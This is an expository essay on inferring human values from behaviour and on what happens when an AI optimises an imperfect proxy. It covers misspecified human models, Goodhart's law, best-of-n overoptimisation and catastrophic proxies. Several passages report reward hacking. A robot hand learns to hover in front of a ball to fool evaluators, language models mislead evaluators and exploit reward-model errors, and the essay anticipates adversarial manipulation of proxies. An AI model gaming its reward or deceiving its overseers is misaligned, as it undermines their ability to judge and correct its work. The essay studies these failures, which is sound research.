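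Preferring the simplest explanation of the woman's behaviour doesn't rule out implausible ones like the anti-rational coffee lover. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Given a program for any pair that fits her behaviour, one more line, which runs the planner on the reward, turns it into a program for the behaviour itself. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour. A program for the behaviour, in turn, needs only a few extra lines to produce the pairs in the last two rows of the table, "ignore the reward and do this" and "score one point for doing this", so those explanations are about as simple as any that fit. Two minus signs turn the tea lover into the anti-rational coffee lover, so these two explanations are also about equally simple, even though they give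 her opposite preferences.

They also argued, without proving it, that the explanation most people would find reasonable is much more complex than these, because it has to record which choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable explanation has to list such quirks as errors, whereas "score one point for whatever she does" counts them as preferences. If they are right, a machine that favoured simplicity would reject the reasonable explanation, though the argument about minus signs doesn't depend on this.

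Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the reasonable explanation is one character long. But they would already need to know that explanation to design the language.

The machine needs an assumption about which values are likely or what counts as sensible behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because observation alone cannot supply them. Even a weak one, that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, rules out the anti-rational coffee lover. Noisy rationality is a much stronger normative assumption. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) cites Armstrong and Mindermann's result as showing that nobody can infer preferences from behaviour alone, which leaves open inferring them from behaviour combined with normative assumptions.

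Even if we rule out absurd explanations, ordinary mistakes are still hard to interpret. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would recognise the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. A machine that assumes noisy rationality cannot tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. A machine that assumes the student overvalues the near future might infer that the student enjoys writing all night. If it acted on that inference, it might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again, which Shah and colleagues would not want.

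"On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" (2019) tests whether a machine can learn people's biases from data. It assumes that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, which narrows the possibilities but doesn't exclude an anti-rational planner, who always chooses the worst action for their own goals. It therefore adds a further assumption, either that the person is close to optimal or that the researchers know what the person wanted in some of the tasks. In tests with simulated people, learning the planner sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong bias. But it required replacing an exact planning calculation with a neural network, whose inaccuracies outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. That loss probably reflects the networks of 2019 more than any flaw in the assumptions.

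### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

A designer who accepts such assumptions still has to write down a model of how people choose, and some of it will be wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remark that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science. Most methods assume that people are perfect optimisers with a fixed discount factor. People offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days typically choose the $110, but on day 30 some of them take the $100 instead of waiting another day. A perfect optimiser with a fixed discount factor would never switch like this.

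Whether such errors matter depends on how much they change the inferred reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two reward functions by how differently they rank policies. A distance of 0 means the same ranking and 1 means the opposite ranking. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart.

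By this measure, an error in β, the number that describes how reliably people choose well, does no harm because it only rescales the inferred reward. The error mattered in the tea example because the machine had data from only four mornings, and β affected how much weight to give them. Skalse and Abate assume instead that the machine is given the person's whole policy.

Errors in the discount factor, or in the machine's model of how the world works, are far more serious. However small the error, the standard models of choice cannot guarantee that the distance between the inferred reward function and the true one is below 0.5, which is about how far away an unrelated reward function would be.

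To see why, suppose that in the walk to work the woman's discount factor is 0.9 but the machine estimates it as 0.91. The machine can add a bonus of 9,100 for arriving at the bakery and a penalty of 10,000 for leaving it without changing any of its predictions, because the discounted penalty is 0.91 × 10,000 = 9,100, which cancels the bonus. At her real discount factor the penalty counts for only 9,000, so the addition makes the bakery route look 100 points better than it is. Scaling up the bonus and penalty together would make this distortion arbitrarily large.

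A reward of 9,100 for reaching a bakery is implausible, and a machine that initially assumed small rewards were more likely would consider it improbable. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that theirs is a worst-case analysis, in which one contrived counterexample defeats a guarantee even if the inference works for most reward functions. Restricting the candidate reward functions could restore the guarantee, but the designer would then need some other reason to believe that the true reward function satisfies the restriction.

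Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They too could construct cases in which a tiny error in the model ruins the inference, but only by distorting the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that happened to be in the data. They then proved that under a condition called strong log-concavity,

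expected squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2/c) × average error of the model

The model's error here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far its predicted probabilities are from the real ones. The positive constant *c* comes from the condition, which roughly requires that making chocolate more rewarding never causes someone who already prefers it to switch to vanilla. When the condition holds, a better model of the person puts a tighter limit on the error in the reward. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases seem to satisfy it, but they also found a simple navigation problem that does not.

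This bound is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem because Hong and colleagues assumed that the correct model would identify a single reward, which excludes the kind of ambiguity in the bakery example. Their experiments also had only one unknown number. In one of them, ten people played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, and the machine had to infer where the pad was. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the machine's model from near-perfect play towards an imitation of the ten players, its estimate of the pad's position improved. This is good evidence that better models help when a designer already knows what form the reward takes, but weaker evidence about human values, whose form nobody knows.

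In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured how much assuming the wrong bias harms a machine's inferences about what someone values. They simulated choosers with known reward functions who were short-sighted, over-optimistic, convinced that they could control chance events, or biased in other ways. When the machine treated a biased chooser as noisily rational, its estimates were sometimes less accurate after observing the behaviour than before. For instance, a short-sighted person who heads for a small prize nearby looks like someone who thinks it nearly as good as the big prize further off. In many cases the machine did much better when it assumed the right type of bias, even if it had the strength wrong.

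Biased behaviour can reveal more about what people value than rational behaviour does. In a driving simulation by Chan and colleagues, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars however much they valued speed, while one who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they valued speed enough. The machine started with four equally likely reward functions. Observing the far-sighted driver left its uncertainty almost unchanged, while observing the short-sighted one reduced it to the equivalent of two equally likely functions. This inference was possible only because the machine had been given how far ahead each driver planned.

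### Judging what one can see

People who rate a machine's work are also reacting to what they think it did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recounts an early experiment with human feedback in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was merely in front of the ball, because it seemed to be holding the ball from the camera's angle. The usual inference treats that approval as a judgment of what the robot actually did, so the robot learns to put its hand in front of the ball instead of grasping it. Collecting more ratings of the same video would not correct the error.

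Lang and Forré propose crediting the approval to what the evaluators believed had happened. They describe behaviour by its features, such as whether the hand grasps the ball, and assume that people value each feature separately. Then

feedback = sum over features of (how strongly the evaluator believes the feature is present × how much they value it)

The true value of the behaviour is calculated in the same way, but from the features that are really present rather than those the evaluator believes are present. Suppose an evaluator gives the video a score of 1, believing they saw a grasp. A machine given both the score and this belief can infer that grasping is worth 1. Hovering contains no grasp, so it is worth nothing.

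Some ambiguity can remain even if the machine knows the evaluator's beliefs perfectly. Suppose the evaluator always assumes that a grasped ball is undamaged. A score of 1 could then mean that the grasp is worth 1 and the ball's condition 0, or the reverse, or that the grasp is worth 3 and an undamaged ball −2. If the robot can grasp the ball and crush it, the value of doing so might be 1, 0 or 3. The evaluator's score for a second video, in which a crushed ball is visible, would resolve the ambiguity. Lang and Forré proved that the ambiguity disappears when the evaluator's beliefs about the different observations vary enough to separate all the combinations of features that can occur.

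A better camera would have solved the problem with the robot hand, but it would not help an evaluator who can see every line of a mathematical proof and lacks the expertise to check it. Lang and Forré also cite experiments in which language models misled people who had too little time or skill to judge the models' answers and programs. If a machine using the proposed correction wrongly infers that an evaluator was fooled, it will attribute their approval to something they never believed they saw.

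### What narrows the ambiguity

People constantly judge what others want and when they are making mistakes, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that humans share normative assumptions that do not come from observation. Building these assumptions into a machine would rule out every row of the tea table except the first, and the machine would probably interpret the late student's behaviour correctly. The assumptions help less where people disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study of a well-known puzzle about risky choices, in which participants differed over which answer was rational and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

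Asking people what they prefer narrows things further, in theory. Skalse and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons between stretches of behaviour, including very short ones, would determine the reward of everything that can happen in the environment. That would settle both the bakery and the bus. But the proof requires people's errors to follow the noisy choice rule exactly, because the frequency of errors reveals the strength of a preference. If people answered with perfect consistency, their answers would reveal only the order of their preferences. For example, if someone always ranks the beach above the museum and the museum above staying in, a machine cannot infer whether they would swap a certain trip to the museum for a coin toss between the beach and staying in.

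Answering a question is also behaviour, so the planner problem still applies. The anti-rational coffee lover would say that she prefers tea. A machine that learns from stated preferences has to make the normative assumption, usually a reasonable one, that people know what they want and are trying to say so.

Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two kinds of evidence leaves less ambiguity about what people value than either leaves alone, provided each answers questions that the other leaves open. They also found that most common kinds of evidence leave similar questions open within one fixed environment, so it is more useful to observe people in several environments. The new bus route, for instance, would show how much the woman wants to go to the beach.

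Evidence about how someone reached a decision can help identify their values when observing more of their choices cannot. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that loses only if he holds one particular pair of cards. She calls, perhaps because she wants his money and has worked out that he is unlikely to hold that pair. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he does hold it. She would make the same move in either case, although the rewards she is pursuing are opposite. If she were a computer program, reading the code would show whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. The reader would still need to know what the program's variables stood for, and the corresponding parts of a human brain are not labelled.

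Human writing is the newest source of help, and it may be the most powerful one for everyday cases. People explain, excuse and criticise each other's actions in writing, and language models learn many of the shared assumptions from it. When asked about the late student, a current model identifies the planning fallacy and does not suggest that the student enjoys missing deadlines. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the model has learned from people's judgements about what counts as a mistake, while the theorem concerns a machine without such judgements.

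A model that learns this way also picks up the disagreements and common errors in what people have written. It has less information about things nobody has described, such as a particular evaluator's false beliefs about AI work that is too complicated to check. Lang and Forré propose using large pretrained models to represent such beliefs, but leave the idea for later experiments to test.

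## What happens when the objective leaves something out or weighs it wrongly

Whatever method a machine uses to learn what people value, it ends up optimising something slightly different. The dinner robot's objective left out the cat. A better-informed robot might include the cat but give it less weight than the protein in a meal. Simple mathematical models show that leaving something out is more reliably harmful than weighing it wrongly, since wrong weights can do anything from almost no damage to a great deal.

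### Attributes that share a budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of numbers, one for each attribute people care about. True utility U rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all be high at once. A function C measures the resources each state of the world uses. It rises with every attribute, and only states with C ≤ 0 are possible. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest value it can take.

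The machine receives a proxy utility that depends on only some of the attributes and increases with each of those. It changes the world gradually until the proxy is as high as resources allow. The model does not specify the machine's route.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its floor. Suppose the machine has settled while some missing attribute is still above its floor. Lowering that attribute a little frees resources without changing the proxy. The machine can then raise the proxy by using those resources on an attribute that the proxy does count, which contradicts the assumption that it had settled.

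Russell said that such a system will "often" push missing variables to extremes. In this model it always does, because every attribute competes for the same resources, which is the assumption to check before applying the model to a real case. A shop that treats its staff worse may save money, or it may lose the customers those staff were looking after. In the second case, lowering the staff's welfare frees no resources, so the proof doesn't apply.

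### A recommender with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that chooses what to show the users of a website. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). True utility is the sum A + B + C + D. Users' attention and the space on the screen are limited, which the model represents by requiring that

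A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

Because the budget counts the square of each attribute, each extra point uses more of the budget than the last. Going from 3 to 4 uses 7 units, and going from 6 to 7 uses 13. Revenue is easy to measure but community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers settle on A + B as the proxy.

Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the site starts with a chronological feed that is good for diversity and well-being, at A = B = 3 and C = D = 6.4. Suppose also that the system raises A and B together and lowers C and D together.

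| A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 4 | 5.8 | 8 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system raises true utility at first, because the site had too little revenue and engagement for its level of diversity. True utility peaks at 20, the highest value the budget allows, and then falls. It drops below its starting level once A and B pass 6.4.

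The last gains in the proxy require the largest reductions in C per unit gained. When A is 7 and C is 1, raising A by a hundredth of a point means lowering C by about seven hundredths. Between the last two rows, the proxy rises by 0.14 and true utility falls by nearly 2. A company that tested the system briefly, while A and B were still below 5, would see revenue, engagement and overall utility all rise, and would have good reason to launch it.

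Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that utility eventually falls below its starting level whichever two of the four attributes the proxy contains.

### How large the loss can get

The site loses a quarter of its original utility, and the loss stops there because C and D have reached zero. Letting them go lower would not increase the loss, because squaring means that a value of −3 uses as much of the resources as a value of 3. Pushing diversity below zero would therefore use up resources instead of freeing them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present the example as meeting the conditions of their theorem about unlimited losses, but it meets them only while the attributes stay above zero.

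An unlimited loss requires a budget in which lowering an attribute always frees something. The philosopher Sven Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, uses one with two attributes, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. True utility is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and the budget is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

If beauty cannot fall below 0, the machine ends with happiness at 4.25 and beauty at 0, so true utility is 4.25. If the floor is −10, happiness reaches 4.32 and true utility is −5.7. If the floor is −1,000, happiness is still 4.32 to two decimal places and true utility is about −996. Lowering the floor from 0 to −1,000 therefore leads the machine to give up a thousand points of beauty for less than a tenth of a point of happiness, because the proxy gives beauty no weight.

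Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem shows that, under general conditions, every incomplete proxy can lead to a loss of utility of any size, provided that the minimum value of a missing attribute is low enough. The theorem requires that, for every level of utility, the set of states that the budget allows and that reach at least that level is compact. Here, compact means that moving far enough in any direction either exceeds the budget or lowers utility below that level. Diminishing returns, where each further unit of resources spent on an attribute adds less utility, usually make these sets compact.

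If the condition fails, at least one incomplete proxy is safe from this guaranteed collapse, though others may not be. Suppose the budget is x + y ≤ 5 and true utility is x + 2y. Each unit moved from *x* to *y* raises true utility by one point, with no diminishing returns, so a machine that counts only *y* does what people want. A machine that counts only *x* moves resources the other way, and each unit it moves lowers true utility by one point.

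Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition. First, it requires that things can get worse without limit. If the worst conceivable world scored −100, every state the budget allows would score at least −101, including states with ever less beauty, so the set of states scoring at least −101 would not be compact. Yet a machine could still make things much worse. Second, compactness doesn't establish that anything will go wrong in a particular case, since the floor may be too high. In the example with a floor of 0, a machine that starts from happiness and beauty of 3 each lowers utility from 6 to 4.25. If it starts from 2 each, it raises utility from 4 to 4.25, and people are slightly better off.

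He proposes a condition on the starting point called Actual Balance. Some attribute missing from the proxy must start above its floor, and every possible state with that attribute at its floor must be worse than the start. The recommender meets this condition because, with no diversity, the site could reach at most 5.8 on each of the other three attributes, a total of 17.3, which is less than the 18.8 it began with. If the site had been wasting most of its budget and started at 3 on everything, its utility would have been 12, and fully optimising the proxy would have raised it to 14.1.

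Given the first theorem, harm follows directly from Actual Balance, so the argument depends almost entirely on whether that condition is true. People can at least ask, about a real system, whether losing all of a given thing would be worse than what we have now, whatever we got in return. To answer, they only need to rank outcomes, not put numbers on them. As Neth points out, though, these theorems describe where optimisation ends up, not how long it takes to get there.

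### Counting everything with the wrong weights

Cross and colleagues study a machine whose objective includes every attribute people value and rises with each one, but may be wrong about how much of one attribute is worth giving up for another. They call this objective a tradeoff proxy. For example, people's true utility might be 2*a* + *b* while the machine maximises *a* + 2*b*. If there are ten units to divide between *a* and *b*, people would put all ten into *a*, for a true utility of 20, while the machine would put all ten into *b*, for a true utility of 10.

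Their result concerns the Pareto frontier, the set of states from which no attribute can rise without another falling. If the set of possible states is bounded, then for every point on the frontier, including the one people like least, some tradeoff proxy ranks it above all other possible states. A powerful enough optimiser with that proxy will end up at that point, whatever method it uses.

Cross and colleagues illustrate this with a machine that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget. Its objective includes the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on both. Better ingredients cost more, so it can serve a few excellent meals, many poor ones or something in between. The owner wants a compromise, but one proxy for the tradeoff leads the machine to serve as many meals as possible and let satisfaction fall to nothing. The proxy's score always rises with satisfaction,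 but never by enough to make up for serving fewer meals.

Listing every attribute gives some protection. The machine won't waste ingredients, because waste lowers an attribute in its objective. It also won't close the kitchen if that would mean no meals and no satisfaction. Cross and colleagues show that a tradeoff proxy can lead to the worst possible state only if, compared with every other state, that state is strictly better on at least one attribute and strictly worse on at least one other. They consider this possible but not very natural.

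The theorem establishes that a terrible tradeoff proxy exists, and Cross and colleagues acknowledge that it gives no probability of training producing one. The recommender gives some idea of how wrong the weights have to be. Suppose the machine counts all four attributes but gives A and B too much weight:

| Weight on A and B, compared with C and D | A and B, each | C and D, each | True utility |
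|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (correct) | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 2 times | 6.3 | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| 3 times | 6.7 | 2.2 | 17.9 |
| 10 times | 7.0 | 0.7 | 15.5 |
| 100 times | 7.07 | 0.07 | 14.3 |
| C and D missing | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 |

Doubling the weight lowers true utility by one point, which still leaves the site better off than when it started, but tripling it leaves the site worse off. Leaving an attribute out is the extreme case of giving it too little weight, and the outcome approaches that case smoothly as its weight falls. The worst point on this frontier, where the whole budget goes to one attribute, is lower still, with a true utility of 10.

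The gentle decline at the top of the table depends on the shape of the budget. Each extra point of A uses more of the budget than the last, so a machine that overvalues A still chooses some C. In the earlier example with ten units to divide, *a* and *b* always trade one for one, so even a slight error in the weights can move all ten units from *a* to *b*. The loss is then small, because a slight error can only change the choice if people value *a* and *b* almost equally. For example, if people value 1.01*a* + *b* and the machine values *a* + 1.01*b*, the machine moves all ten units to *b* and true utility falls from 10.1 to 10.

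### Does this answer Neth's criticism?

Neth objects more broadly that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model only one way to approximate an objective, which is to leave things out. A proxy can also include every attribute but combine them too simply, for instance by using x + y because nobody knows the right weights. Or it can measure something that people don't value in itself but that usually goes along with something they do value.

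Cross and colleagues cite this criticism and offer tradeoff proxies in response. These include Neth's unweighted sum, and they also work with values that have a lower limit, which avoids his objection to compactness. But Cross and colleagues prove only that *some* complete proxy leads to the worst point on the frontier, whereas under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's conditions, *every* incomplete proxy leads to disaster if the floors are low enough.

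The proxy they construct in the proof is also far from simple. They curve it around the set of possible states so that it touches the set at exactly the point they have chosen. Neth asked about proxies simpler than people's real values, and those may do quite well. Suppose people value 2a + b and the budget is a² + b² ≤ 100. The best achievable utility is 22.4, and a machine that maximises the unweighted sum a + b gets 21.2. So the 2026 result shows that a complete list of attributes does not guarantee safety, but it does not show how dangerous it is to simplify the weights.

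Tradeoff proxies don't cover the case where the machine measures a stand-in, such as the number of papers a department publishes instead of the quality of its research. Neth covers this case by noting that the first theorem needs only the *proxy* to rise with the attributes it counts. If people care about *x* and the machine counts *y*, then *x* is a missing attribute and ends at its minimum. This also explains why a correlation that held before can vanish under optimisation. A department that once published more when it did better research can respond to pressure by publishing many variations of the same paper.

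### Updating the proxy

In the recommender example, the proxy A + B worked until A and B reached 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore propose that people revise the objective as the world changes. At regular intervals, a person looks at the current state and gives the machine a new proxy, keeps the old one or switches the machine off. In a 2021 interview on Imbue's podcast (*Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT*), Hadfield-Menell said that proxies used this way give "local directions of improvement" instead of defining what people want in the long run.

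To choose the attributes for the proxy, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources the increase uses. In the recommender, this is 1 divided by twice the attribute's current value. Sensitivity starts at 0.17 for revenue and engagement and 0.08 for diversity and well-being, so A + B is the right initial proxy. When all four attributes are at 5, each has a sensitivity of 0.1, and beyond that point diversity and well-being are the better use of resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the proxy contains the most sensitive attributes, then close enough to the current state, any increase in the proxy is an increase in true utility.

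The proof assumes that the machine doesn't waste anything. Otherwise, it might destroy a thousand points of diversity to gain a thousandth of a point of revenue, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. In *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), the paper's supplement of proofs, the assumption is that the machine will not "purposelessly decrease" anything its proxy leaves out. The proof also requires that the machine change the world slowly compared with the interval between reviews and not interfere with people's ability to revise its objective.

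These conditions guarantee improvement, but not the best outcome. To reach the best outcome, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also require the machine to hold every attribute outside the proxy constant. The person then repeatedly gives it the most and the least sensitive attributes to trade against each other. On the recommender site, the first proxy could be A + C. The machine holds B and D constant while it raises A and lowers C until both are at about 5. The second proxy, B + D, then brings those two to 5 as well, and true utility reaches 20.

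The second proxy includes D, the well-being of the community, which the designers had left out because they could hardly measure it. Neth's main objection is that the remedy requires designers to measure any attribute when its turn comes, although people use proxies because they can't measure everything that matters. Designers also have to know how much each attribute currently adds to true utility, and the machine has to hold the other attributes constant, including those nobody can measure. The remedy also assumes that the designers have the right weights, since each new proxy has to match true utility on the attributes it mentions. A designer who believed that revenue was worth three times as much as diversity would stop the first exchange in the wrong place.

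A less demanding approach is to accept that the proxy will probably be wrong and limit how far the machine can optimise it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) supports this by counting the bits of information that a proxy carries about the true reward. Unless that number is astronomical, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the proxy causes a catastrophe. But for any number of bits, some proxy improves on the present situation if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, provided that some of the policies available without any information are better than others.

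Neth suggests a version that people could use without measuring every attribute. They build the best proxy they can, let the machine optimise it, stop when things seem to be getting worse overall, and then try to build a better proxy. This may never reach the best outcome, and it may do harm from the first step, but people only need to know whether true utility is rising or falling. Even that can be hard, because things may get worse for reasons unrelated to the machine, and the machine's own effects may take time to appear. On the recommender site, true utility starts to fall when revenue and engagement pass 5, and all the gains are gone by 6.4. If damage to the community takes a year to show, the site could pass both points before anyone had a reason to stop.

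## How small an error is enough

An objective that ignores diversity, or gives revenue twice its proper weight, is wrong about nearly every state of the world. A learned proxy can also be right about almost every outcome but badly wrong about a few rare ones. Tests on ordinary cases would rarely reveal such an error, but a machine that searches for high scores may quickly find those outcomes.

### Picking the best of many

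Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example in which a language model has three possible answers to a prompt:

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature that happened to be rewarded in the training data. Answer C has a lot of that feature. On the answers the model ordinarily gives, the proxy's correlation with true quality is still 0.88, and when the model produces two different answers, the proxy scores the better one higher 92% of the time.

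Now suppose the system draws *n* answers and shows the user the one with the highest proxy reward, a method called best-of-*n* sampling. It shows C if C turns up at all, which has probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. It shows B only if every answer is B, which has probability 0.49ⁿ. Otherwise it shows A. This gives

expected true quality = 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98ⁿ − 0.3 × 0.49ⁿ

| Number of samples | Chance of showing C | Average proxy reward | Average true quality |
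|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 19 | 32% | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The first few samples help because they make it unlikely that the system has only B to choose from. Quality peaks at four samples, and from 19 samples onwards the user would do better with a single random answer. The proxy reward rises throughout the table, so it does not show this decline. Gans also applies the example to RLHF, where the model likewise comes to give only answer C as training optimises the proxy more strongly.

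Choosing the option with the highest score creates a selection effect, because a high score can come from high quality or from an error in the option's favour. The chosen option is therefore usually more overrated than a typical one, and a wider search makes it more likely that an error determines the choice.

Making the error rarer delays the loss but doesn't prevent it. If the model gave answer C a hundred times less often, the system would need about 1,800 samples, instead of 19, before its choice became worse than a random answer. The accuracy a proxy needs to be safe to optimise therefore depends on how hard the system searches.

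### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people put pressure on it to control something. Goodhart's law is best known in Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law, which often occur together.

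Regressional Goodhart occurs when selecting on a proxy selects for noise along with quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player. This looks like the easiest variant to handle, because we can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much to discount a high score.

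In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves outside the range where the proxy and the goal are correlated. Among ordinary candidates, taller people may well be better at basketball, but the tallest man on record, at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. Data from ordinary candidates would not have shown where the correlation stops holding.

Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe a reward model that learns to score long answers higher because informative answers tend to be long. A system that optimises this reward model writes longer answers that are no more informative.

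In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with its own goals manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought the language models they tested in 2022 were too weak to do this. They warned that the regularities they had measured might break down once models could.

### Rare but enormous errors

How much damage noise can do depends on how often it produces extreme values. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as

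U = V + X

where V is the true value and X is the error. They compare light-tailed errors, whose extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast, with heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than that.

Suppose that V has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the error is independent of it. The table gives the expected true value of an output with a given proxy reward, first for a normal error with the same spread as V, then for a heavy-tailed one (a Student *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom):

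| Proxy reward | Expected true value, light-tailed error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

With the normal error, an output that scores 10 most likely has a true value of about 5 and an error of about 5, so higher scores keep indicating better outputs. With the heavy-tailed error, a very high score almost always comes from an enormous error, so it is weak evidence of quality. Kwa and colleagues proved that in such cases the expected true value returns to its ordinary average as the score goes to infinity. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the outputs end up no worse on average than before optimisation.

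El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also model the proxy as the sum of a goal and an error, and find that normally distributed errors weaken the proxy only slightly. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest scores, as in the last column of the table.

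Developers who use RLHF usually penalise the system for moving away from the model they started with, measuring the distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They hope this keeps the system to outputs that the reward model scores accurately. Kwa and colleagues proved that this precaution fails when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, because a policy can then reach arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original model.

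If the original model's scores follow the heavy-tailed distribution above, a new policy can raise the average score by 10 by producing outputs that score above 1,000 one time in a hundred. Its divergence from the original is then about 0.15. If it instead produces outputs that score above a million one time in 100,000, the gain is the same but the divergence is only 0.0003. Nearly all of its outputs are then the same as before, so it is no more useful than the original model. If the scores were normal with standard deviation 1, raising the average by 10 would require a divergence of at least 50.

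A policy like this is only one of many that score well, and Kwa and colleagues think training under a fixed penalty would more likely produce a different one. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found no clear evidence of them. The scores of 16,000 passages written by a chat model looked roughly normally distributed. They then used an optimisation program to search for strings of text with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best of these strings 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 in average reward at a divergence of about 13, a very small gain for that much divergence. The search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so it may have missed enormous errors.

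Light-tailed errors are reassuring only if they are also independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the proxy is correct on average at every level of quality. Its errors are light-tailed, but they affect only outputs of middling quality, with true values between −1 and 1. An output whose true value is 10 is far rarer than a middling one that scores 10 by mistake. The true value of the highest-scoring outputs therefore stays at 1 or below, however high the scores go. The error on answer C also depends on quality, since the proxy overrates only the worst answer, and none of the three proxy rewards is extreme.

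### One wrong state

A low average error therefore doesn't limit the harm. Cross and colleagues' theorem about tradeoff proxies concerns wrong weights, but they also proved two results about objectives that are correct almost everywhere. Both results assume that the machine optimises without limit, and in both a proxy is catastrophic if every such optimiser ends up at the state people value least.

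They illustrate the first result with a machine that controls two railway switches. Two trains are approaching a junction, and each can go straight on or turn:

| Setting | Value to people | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is right about three settings out of four, but the machine still causes a crash. Twenty switches would give just over a million settings, and one wrong value could still lead to a crash. Cross and colleagues proved that if people give no state the maximum value of 1, a catastrophic proxy can pass a test that allows even one wrong value.

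The guarantee improves when many states are perfect, because a catastrophic proxy must then undervalue all of them as well as overvalue the worst state. If 100,000 of a million states were perfect, a proxy with an error rate below 10% could not be catastrophic. It could still give the crash a value of 1, the same as the perfect states, and a machine using that proxy would have no reason to avoid the crash or to prefer it.

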